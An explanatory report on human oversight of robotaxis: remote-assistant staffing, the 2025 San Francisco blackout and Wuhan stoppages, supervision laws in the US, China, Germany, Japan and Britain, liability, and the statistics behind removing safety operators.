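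This is only an upper limit, and the true frequency could be much lower, perhaps one request every 50 or 200 miles. Assistants who were busy half the time would answer at most one every 11 miles. The limit also depends on how long each request is assumed to take. Waymo describes the average time to a reply as a matter of seconds, and if each answer took an assistant only 20 seconds, the limit would be one request every 1.9 miles.

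It covers only answered requests. The cars also send questions that they end up resolving themselves, and with those included, the total could be far more than 70 people could answer.

Seventy people can't be steering 1,500 cars or watching the road for them, which rules out the hidden drivers that some sceptics suspect. But the same numbers would be consistent with either a car that needs a person once a day or a much less capable one that needs a person on every trip.

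### The figure that seven companies withheld

The seven companies that refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles use remote assistance explained themselves in different ways, or not at all:

| Company | Reason given for withholding the frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and the company is confident in its procedures |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and without a standard measure the figures could mislead; also commercially confidential |
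| Motional | None |
| Nuro | Details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | The raw number is not material to how well the cars perform; also trade secrets |
| Zoox | None |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that if a company's cars rely heavily on people, this undermines its claims of autonomy, and that the public should know how much they rely on them. Missy Cummings, the co-author of the missile experiment, says in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

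May Mobility and Waymo have a point that request rates are hard to compare between companies. One company's cars may request help whenever a situation is slightly uncertain, while another's do so only when stuck, which would make the more cautious company look worse. Waymo wrote that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, but that could mean better cars or just a higher threshold for requesting help. Still, this supports adopting a common definition, such as the number of answers per 1,000 miles that changed the vehicle's plan, more than it supports publishing nothing.

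Other companies' disclosures weaken the trade-secret argument. A competitor would learn something about Waymo's progress from its request rate, but WeRide voluntarily gives investors its staffing ratio, and Cruise published much more in 2023. Cruise said that its cars triggered a remote session every four to five miles, that many of these sessions ended before a person had looked, and that cars were in a session 2 to 4% of the time.

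That last figure is the most useful kind because it combines the frequency and length of requests. Multiplied by 15 to 20 cars, it implies that each Cruise assistant was busy between 30 and 80% of the time. Anyone could use this to check whether Cruise had enough staff, but outsiders can't do the same for the seven companies that answered Markey.

Cummings's inference also goes too far. A high request rate may be expensive without being dangerous, as Koopman argues, and it may reflect caution. The public has most reason to worry about how a fleet behaves when its vehicles make more requests than its staff can handle.

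### The evening the traffic lights went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and this worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

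At some junctions, though, a car would request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe and appropriate to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the trouble began at about 5 pm, when confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies slowed. Cars waiting at junctions where the traffic lights were out added to the traffic, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, an assistant who answers one car may achieve nothing until somebody frees the car in front, so the requests are not independent of one another, which violates an assumption of Erlang C.

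The published totals don't explain the backlog on their own. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, the work would have taken 117 hours, which 70 assistants could have done in an hour and 40 minutes. (Waymo had 70 on duty two months later, but has not given a number for that evening.) The requests must have been concentrated in a short period, taken much longer than a minute each, or needed assistants with a particular certification. The assistants were also serving Waymo's other cities that Saturday evening.

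Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the backlog grew as the blackout continued into the evening and more cars met dark junctions, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The sun set just before 5 pm, so darkness may have made it harder for the cars to identify what was around them, though Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage.

The mobile network may also have caused delays. According to LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson initially said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing doesn't mention this. If the network was failing, extra assistants would have helped less than if queueing were the only cause.

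Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, nearly an hour after the surge began. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo should have suspended service earlier. The timeline supports his view, since the power had been out for hours and a growing queue is easiest to deal with in the first few minutes.

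### Two queues, one for cars and one for callers

At a hearing in January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

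That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because it doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a 40-minute one, and Waymo did not release the durations. It also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the stops the cars themselves caused. Waymo told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to get off the street, and many would have had to cross more dark junctions to do so.

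City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building while a dispatcher waited on hold. One bus or tram ran 41 minutes late.

Making an ambulance crew wait is harder to excuse than making a car wait. A car stopped at a dark signal can wait for remote help without endangering its own passenger, so a company may decide that an occasional long wait is acceptable. A dispatcher calling about a blocked ambulance needs help immediately, and such calls are most likely to come when the cars also need help. If a company staffs its incident team for an average evening, the team will be too small when dispatchers most need it. San Francisco had already had a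 warning during unrest in June 2025, when its dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting effective help.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now marks areas that are in a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, the company said it could bring in more people during major incidents, but its manager for incident response could not say how many.

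Supervisors at that hearing focused on the number of assistants and on how many are in the Philippines. Jain answered that location had made no difference in the power cut, which is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when requests are queued for minutes. The number of assistants did matter, but hiring enough for a tenfold surge would leave most of them idle on normal days. Waymo chose the better remedy, which is to have the cars send fewer requests.

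However, the confirmation was a safeguard, and a car that crosses a dark junction without it has to judge the junction correctly by itself. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them involved a person. Blackout marking prepares the fleet for another blackout but may not help in an earthquake or a mobile network failure. Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate remote assistance. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise would be more informative than a staffing ratio because it could show how long callers to the hotline wait for an answer when hundreds of cars have stopped.

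### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

The closest parallel in China had a different cause. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on roads in Wuhan, some of them on an expressway. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said 100 or more cars stopped. Apollo Go has over 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global (2026). There were minor collisions but no injuries. Police blamed a suspected "system failure". Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

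One passenger, a man surnamed Lu, was stuck in the middle of a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which the car's help line repeatedly disconnects him. He eventually got through to customer service by phone.

The San Francisco cars could still drive and were waiting for permission, so faster answers would have cleared many of them. If the Wuhan cars had lost a system they needed to move, no remote assistant could have got them moving, and the response would have depended on how many people could talk to passengers and how many crews could reach the cars. At WeRide's ratio of one assistant to 40 cars, a hundred stopped cars would have two or three assistants. If those assistants had to make a five-minute call to each passenger, the last passenger would wait more than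 two and a half hours.

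## What does the law require of a human supervisor?

During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. California now requires robotaxi companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The rule is among the regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Few laws on human supervision are this exact. Most specify when a person must be in the vehicle and who may do the job, but let the company decide how many people to have on call.

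### When someone must be in the vehicle

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles in California needs three permits in turn. The first allows testing only with a safety operator on board, the second allows driverless testing, and the third allows commercial deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety operator to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the automated driving system and be able to take over immediately. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a car needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment and a heavy truck needs a million, including 200,000 in California. Half of each total comes from driving with a safety operator.

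A company may still need safety operators after it gets the second permit. Before it adds a new area, type of road, vehicle model or time of day to its driverless testing, it must show 25,000 miles of testing with an operator, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. The DMV can also require a company to put a person back in the vehicle as a condition of keeping its testing permit.

Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has four programmes, covering pilot and deployment services with and without a driver. Waymo holds the full driverless deployment permit, while Zoox has only pilot permits and cannot charge fares, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Tesla's California service is outside all four. Because a person supervises every car from the driver's seat, the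 state treats it as a chauffeured service, like a limousine company.

Texas does not require a safety operator at any stage. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, a company needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs driverless vehicles commercially, but it does not have to drive a set number of supervised miles first. The company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give the authorities an emergency plan that includes how to contact a support specialist while the vehicles are operating. The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) still described the system as new in June 2026.

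Washington, DC, allows testing only with a safety operator. A bill before its council in November 2026 would allow driverless testing and then robotaxi services by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

In China, the transport ministry's 2023 trial guidelines call for a safety officer aboard automated buses and, as a rule, trucks. City governments may let fully automated taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Shenzhen's own regulations, in force since 2022, allow fully automated vehicles without a driver on roads that the city designates, and Beijing's took effect in April 2025. WeRide's 40 vehicles per assistant far exceeds the ministry's limit of three, so either cities have accepted looser terms or WeRide's assistants don't count as safety officers under the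 guidelines.

### The dispute over empty truck cabs

California banned driverless heavy trucks until April 2026, and its legislature twice tried to keep a person in the cab permanently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in 2023 and a similar one in 2024. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that he vetoed the first on the grounds that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

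The DMV's new rules lifted the ban on driverless trucks but limit where they can go. The trucks must keep to specified routes. They may use local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. The rules exclude oversize loads and bulk liquids in tankers.

On 5 August 2026 the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued several California agencies over the state's rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

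Other states have had similar disputes. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* lists these proposals from early 2026, and the Colorado bill comes from Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026):

| State | Proposal | Stage in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Referendum on requiring a human operator in commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds | Before the legislature; the governor had vetoed a direct requirement in 2025 |
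| Florida | A licensed operator in every automated commercial vehicle | Introduced |
| Kentucky | A commercially licensed driver in every fully automated truck | Introduced |
| New York | A human operator in automated trucks over 10,000 pounds | In a Senate committee |
| Missouri | Driverless cars and trucks allowed statewide, with no local bans | Two House bills out of committee |

Unions raise concerns about both safety and jobs. A Colorado driver quoted by Teamsters Local 455 says that mountain roads are hard enough already and that the trucks threaten thousands of livelihoods. In Missouri, the union leader Jacob Hummel told lawmakers that naming the ADS as the legal driver would also weaken worker protections tied to a driver's status. Todd Spencer, president of an association for owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, argues in Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety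 concerns, lack of transparency* that driverless trucks have not been shown to be safe at scale across varied terrain, weather and traffic, and that the public can't check because safety reporting is voluntary.

Developers accept a supervised stage but reply that a truck which must always carry a person defeats the purpose of building a driverless one. In CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, Daniel Goff of Kodiak, a self-driving truck developer, welcomed the state's staged rules as allowing innovation while keeping strong state oversight. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), a think tank's commentary, calls the Teamsters' lawsuit obstructionist.

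A person who has watched a reliable ADS for hours is bad at catching its rare mistakes, which weakens the safety argument for requiring a permanent operator. Someone in the cab is more useful after the truck stops, when they can check the load, talk to the police and set out warning triangles, which federal rules have assumed a driver would do. This is a reason to have help nearby, though not necessarily in every truck. The argument that an operator requirement protects jobs doesn't depend on how well operators watch, and legislators could debate it more honestly as a question about jobs. The sponsor of New York's bill says automation threatens nearly 80,000 people, but that is the number who now drive tractor-trailers and buses in the state, not a forecast of how many would lose their jobs.

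### When someone must be on call

When a vehicle operates without a driver, California requires a communications link that the company monitors continuously, and the staff who answer the emergency line must know the vehicle's situation. Remote assistants must be able to do more than give advice. They must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. Each company must also tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available, and report its average and maximum latency. Several companies withheld such details from Senator Markey, and giving them to a regulator does not make them public.

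California's legislature considered setting a minimum ratio of remote workers to robotaxis. An early version of SB 1246, the bill on remote staff and emergencies, required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A later version changed that to one for every five, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The Reason Foundation objected that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often the vehicles need help.

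A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would be wasteful on almost every day of the year but valuable when requests surge. The invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles in the staffing example needed 23 assistants to answer promptly on an ordinary day. A rule requiring one assistant for every three vehicles would require 334, each busy for about three minutes an hour. One for every five would require 200, each busy for five minutes an hour. But when every vehicle requested help ten times as often, the fleet needed 167 assistants at once, which either rule would have provided.

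Newsom signed California's SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will need "local incident technicians" who can go to a blocked street, and must notify local governments during systemwide failures. Its list of the main requirements doesn't include a staffing ratio. Local penalties will apply if a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The bill also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions a company may have at once, according to its digest, published by CalMatters. That would help with an overloaded network, but it doesn't guarantee that enough people are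 there to answer.

The revised Washington, DC, bill would let the city's taxi regulator set such a ratio, limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

### Germany, Japan and Britain define the supervisor

American rules mostly place duties on the company. Germany and Japan have created a supervisor's job in their road traffic laws, while Britain divides the role between a person in the vehicle and a licensed organisation.

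| | Germany | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Technical supervisor | Supervisor of a "specified automated operation" | User-in-charge, or a licensed operator where there is none |
| Who holds it | A person | A person appointed by the permit holder | A person in the vehicle, or an organisation |
| Main duty | Approve manoeuvres; switch off the ADS when necessary | Respond to incidents; end the trip if remote monitoring fails | User: take over on request. Operator: detect and deal with problems |
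| Driver in law while the ADS drives? | No | No | No, though the user keeps some duties |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since July 2021 | In force since April 2023 | Passed in May 2024; government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |

The German technical supervisor resembles a remote assistant with legal duties. When the vehicle cannot continue, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it is safe. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. The implementing ordinance requires an engineering or similar technical qualification, which is far more than any of the seven US companies said it requires of its assistants. Such a qualification may suit someone who diagnoses a faulty vehicle, but it has little to do with recognising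 a school bus's signals.

Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, which began in December 2025 as a five-year trial. It treats the person at the remote controls as the driver. Technical supervisors and remote drivers could therefore work for the same company, in the same building and at similar screens, but have different legal duties.

In Japan, the supervisor can be in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station. They must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the operation immediately if it fails. After a crash, the supervisor calls the emergency services and sends someone to the scene. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, issues the permit for a Level 4 service. This helps explain why the supervisor's job is more like an incident responder's than an adviser's.

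Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a user-in-charge as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while it drives itself. This person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over after a proper request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The Act counts a vehicle as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, so a vehicle would not qualify if a safety operator were watching it remotely, ready to intervene immediately.

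### Who may do the job, and from where

California's testing rules set very different standards for three kinds of supervisor:

| | Safety operator | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Correct class, held for three years | Correct class, held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same | No standard set |
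| Individual state permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | The ADS, defensive driving and recovery from hazards | Certification for each remote driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Drug and alcohol testing programme | For heavy trucks | For heavy trucks | Not required |

In December 2025, the California DMV (2025) drafted rules that would extend the remote-staff requirements to vehicles in commercial service. The standards are sensible for people who may have to steer, but weak for assistants. Assistants don't need a clean record or an alcohol and drug test, even though a wrong answer from them can send a vehicle past a school bus. The rules require companies to certify assistants for each type of question, as Waymo already did, but let each company decide what counts as a pass.

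The DMV's rules also don't specify which country must issue an assistant's licence, so they appear to accept a Philippine one, and SB 1246 won't change that.

Florida law already requires a "remote human operator" to be in the United States and hold a US licence. Senator Markey's office (2026) told Waymo in a February letter that Florida was the only state with such a rule. The statute defines a remote human operator as someone who engages or monitors the vehicle from elsewhere. A company whose assistants only answer questions could argue that they do neither, and Waymo says its assistants do not continuously monitor any car. It is therefore less certain than Markey's letter suggests that the rule covers assistants who only give advice.

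When Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026, his office (2026) announced that he was working on a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, latency and qualifications, and require reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate. Legal 500's account of federal action in November describes only a warning letter from NHTSA about blocked emergency crews and a national strategy that creates no binding obligations.

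Two broader federal bills would affect these jobs more. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Republican congressman Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, would create a national framework for automated vehicles. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) reports that the January draft would override state restrictions and allow trucks without a cab, which would have no seat for a safety operator. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill released on 17 May, would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. The bill would still require a person aboard for hazardous loads and school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

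The highway bill would also require remote staff who perform the driving task to hold a commercial licence and work in the United States, and would count their monitoring time as driving. If regulators applied this to assistants who only advise, Aurora would have to change its arrangements, because it asks assistants for an ordinary licence and gives them 12-hour shifts, while federal rules limit cargo drivers to 11 hours at the wheel. Both bills were still proposals when the accounts above were written. If Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

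### When the assistant is wrong

Suppose the Austin case had ended differently. An assistant tells the car that a school bus's signals are off, the ADS accepts the answer, and the car hits a child.

In Germany, the family would claim first from the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it. The keeper is liable without proof of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident if the ADS was operating. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. The family could also sue the supervisor for negligence, and the €10 million limit would not apply to that claim. Prosecutors could charge the supervisor with causing injury by negligence.

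The supervisor might argue that the manufacturer was also at fault. German law requires the vehicle to check a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to go to a minimal risk condition if it would endanger people. A car that drove past the bus because of one wrong answer arguably failed to do this. But the law refers to manoeuvres, and a court would have to decide whether an answer about warning lights counts as one.

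In Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the family would claim from the vehicle's insurer, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation would answer to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and the licensed operator would answer for how it handles problems, including the competence of its staff. The assistant would not be the driver, so ordinary driving offences would not apply, though general criminal law still could.

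The family is well protected in either country. The assistant faces more legal risk in Germany, where the law assigns duties specifically to that role. An assistant who fears prosecution may refuse to approve anything doubtful, which would have been the right result in the school bus case. Britain's approach puts more of the pressure on the company, which seems better because the company chose the question, the training and the rule for accepting an answer, and can change all three.

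American law is less settled. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the manufacturer a notice, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The notice covers the violation but doesn't determine compensation. The federal highway bill would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck a driver's duties for real-time driving, but it expressly leaves civil liability to the courts. A jury might therefore have to divide the blame between the assistant's employer and the developer, which are often the same company.

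### Rules that last too long or end too soon

If a law requires a person in every truck, that job will last until legislators repeal the law, however good the ADS becomes. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) reported in September on a proposal that would have the same effect for driverless cars by requiring a driver, paid at least the minimum wage. Not passing a law can also preserve the job. *Illinois Teamsters Demand Lawmakers Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (Teamsters Joint Council 25, 2026) lists Minnesota, New York, Virginia, Washington state and Washington, DC, among the places that had cancelled or postponed plans to expand legalisation.

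A 2024 Kentucky law required a person aboard automated trucks over 62,000 pounds only through July 2026. When legislators set that date, they could not know how well the trucks would be performing by then, so they risked ending the requirement too early.

California's mileage rule is also a weak test. At 55 mph, 500,000 miles takes about 9,100 hours, which ten full-time operators could complete in less than six months. If a truck covers that distance without a certain kind of dangerous failure, the company can be 95% confident only that such failures occur less than once every 167,000 miles or so (the distance divided by three). For a car that covers 50,000 miles without one, the figure is about 17,000 miles. Uber's fleet had covered about 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop before the fatal crash there.

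In addition to mileage, the DMV requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. It can refuse a permit if the evidence is insufficient. Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", so the decision depends heavily on the judgment of the officials who read the safety case.

Better data should help them. Companies must now report monthly every time a safety operator took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened. But these reports leave out the failures that operators missed, which matter most when a company asks to remove the operator.

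## When has the safety operator left the robotaxi, and when has one come back?

A company must decide that its cars are ready to drive without a safety operator, and regulators can then refuse a permit. Tesla, Motional and Nuro each removed the safety operator in at least one US location during 2026. Waymo had done so years earlier, but in November 2026 it stopped carrying passengers on freeways and continued testing there with people behind the wheel.

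### How a company empties the seat

Operators first supervise the cars on the streets where the service will run. Engineers replay in simulation the moments when operators took control, add situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, and stage some of those on closed tracks. De Boer lists encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations among the scenarios Nuro uses, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*. A computer can simulate thousands of variations of one junction overnight, but it can only simulate situations that a car has recorded or an engineer has thought of.

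The safety case is an argument built from this material. Its main claim might be that the car can drive certain streets, at certain hours, without unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car yields to fire engines and stops safely if a sensor fails, and each needs its own evidence. If nobody listed a hazard, evidence for the other claims can't make up for the omission. The argument also applies only to the operating domain in the main claim, so a good safety case for city streets doesn't justify removing the operator on a freeway.

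The company then runs the cars empty, later with employees as passengers, and finally with the public. Employee rides test how the small jobs the operator used to do get done without one, such as closing a door a passenger left open or explaining why the car has stopped.

### How long the supervised stages lasted

| Service | Supervised from | Driverless from | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, city streets | 2009 | October 2020, for the public | About 11 years |
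| Waymo, freeways | 2012 or earlier | 2024 for employees, November 2025 for paying riders | At least 12 years |
| Tesla, Austin | June 2025 | January 2026 for some cars, apparently the whole fleet by August | 7 to 14 months |
| Motional on Uber, Las Vegas | March 2026 | 2 December 2026 | About 9 months |
| Nuro, Lucid and Uber, Bay Area | December 2025 | 24 November 2026, testing only | About 11 months |

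Waymo got California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018 (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). Its cars needed a safety driver on freeways until 2024, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. So for several years Waymo ran cars without an operator on other roads while still requiring one on freeways.

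Tesla started in Austin with a monitor in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. It counts miles without a monitor from 22 January 2026, but it had moved some of the monitors into cars that followed the robotaxis. A monitor in a following car can't reach the robotaxi's brake pedal and costs as much as one in the passenger seat.

The mileage suggests that the real change came in the summer. Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by its earnings call on 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), or about 2,100 a day since January. The total had passed a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), or more than 14,000 a day since the call. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described the signs of a fully unsupervised fleet on 20 August,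 during that period.

By November Tesla offered driverless rides to the public in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). It ran them around the clock in Austin and Dallas. In December it still used human drivers in California.

Motional's driverless cars in Las Vegas are limited to the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Nuro's system, fitted to Lucid's electric SUV, is at an earlier stage. It drives without an operator in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities. Uber employees will ride next, and the partners, who had aimed to open the service in 2026, now hope to do so in the first quarter of 2027.

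These periods measure different things, so they don't show that the time needed for supervision has fallen from a decade to less than a year. Waymo's period starts with its research. Motional was already recording its cars' remote interactions in 2022, so its nine months on Uber were only the last part of a longer process. Tesla had data from its customers, who had driven more than 16 billion km with its driver-assistance system while responsible for watching the road. Later developers probably move faster because they have better software and Waymo's example, but a newcomer shouldn't count on nine months being enough.

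### Why deaths are a slow measure

Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A company whose fleet has driven *n* miles without such a crash can be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is below 3/*n*.

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million), or 250 million, miles to show a lower rate, and 500 million to show that it was twice as safe. With one death, showing a lower rate would take about 395 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

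Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. That distance passed the first threshold, but there had been a death along the way. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit and killed by another car, whose driver fled. If that were the only death, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average.

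This test is harsh because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while here a death that Waymo's car hardly caused is counted against Waymo. The national average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city streets. And the formula assumes a constant rate, although the companies keep changing their software.

Injury crashes can show sooner than deaths whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, because they are far more common. Going by the benchmark in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A fleet with no injuries could show that it was doing better than them after roughly 800,000 miles, about a three-hundredth of the distance needed for deaths. But relying on injuries assumes that a car that rarely injures people will also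 rarely kill them, which is reasonable for ordinary city collisions but less so for a rare mistake at 65 mph.

### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo's latest results, published in September 2026, cover five metropolitan areas and count crashes regardless of fault. The totals below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
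|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain gaps of this size. Even for the rarest type of crash, the three recorded are consistent with a true rate of at most about 13% of the human rate. Any serious doubt has to be about the human benchmark. Waymo takes it from police records for the areas where its cars drive, adjusts for location and type of road, and adds an estimate of unreported injuries. The comparison can't account for some factors, such as the time of day, and it includes almost no driving in snow.

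The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison with data from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had 4% more, though the sample there was small. The close agreement with Waymo's own result on injuries is good support for the company's method, but the study covers less than a fifth of Waymo's present mileage.

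Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. That matters for judging how capable the software is, but much less to a pedestrian, who benefits equally from either. Koopman complains in the same article that such totals work as publicity and hide the awkward incidents. Waymo's trouble on freeways supports his complaint, since the benchmark excludes freeways.

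Comparing robotaxis with ordinary drivers also doesn't show whether a car is less safe alone than with a trained operator watching it. IIHS counted 89 Waymo crashes that a human driver would probably have reported, 64 of them in driverless cars. A fair comparison of cars with and without operators would need the mileage for both groups, and would have to allow for companies keeping operators where their cars are least proven.

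### Tesla's first safety report

Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report covers about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October 2026. According to the Russian-language summary *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), there were no injury crashes, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated from local police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes in which airbags deployed.

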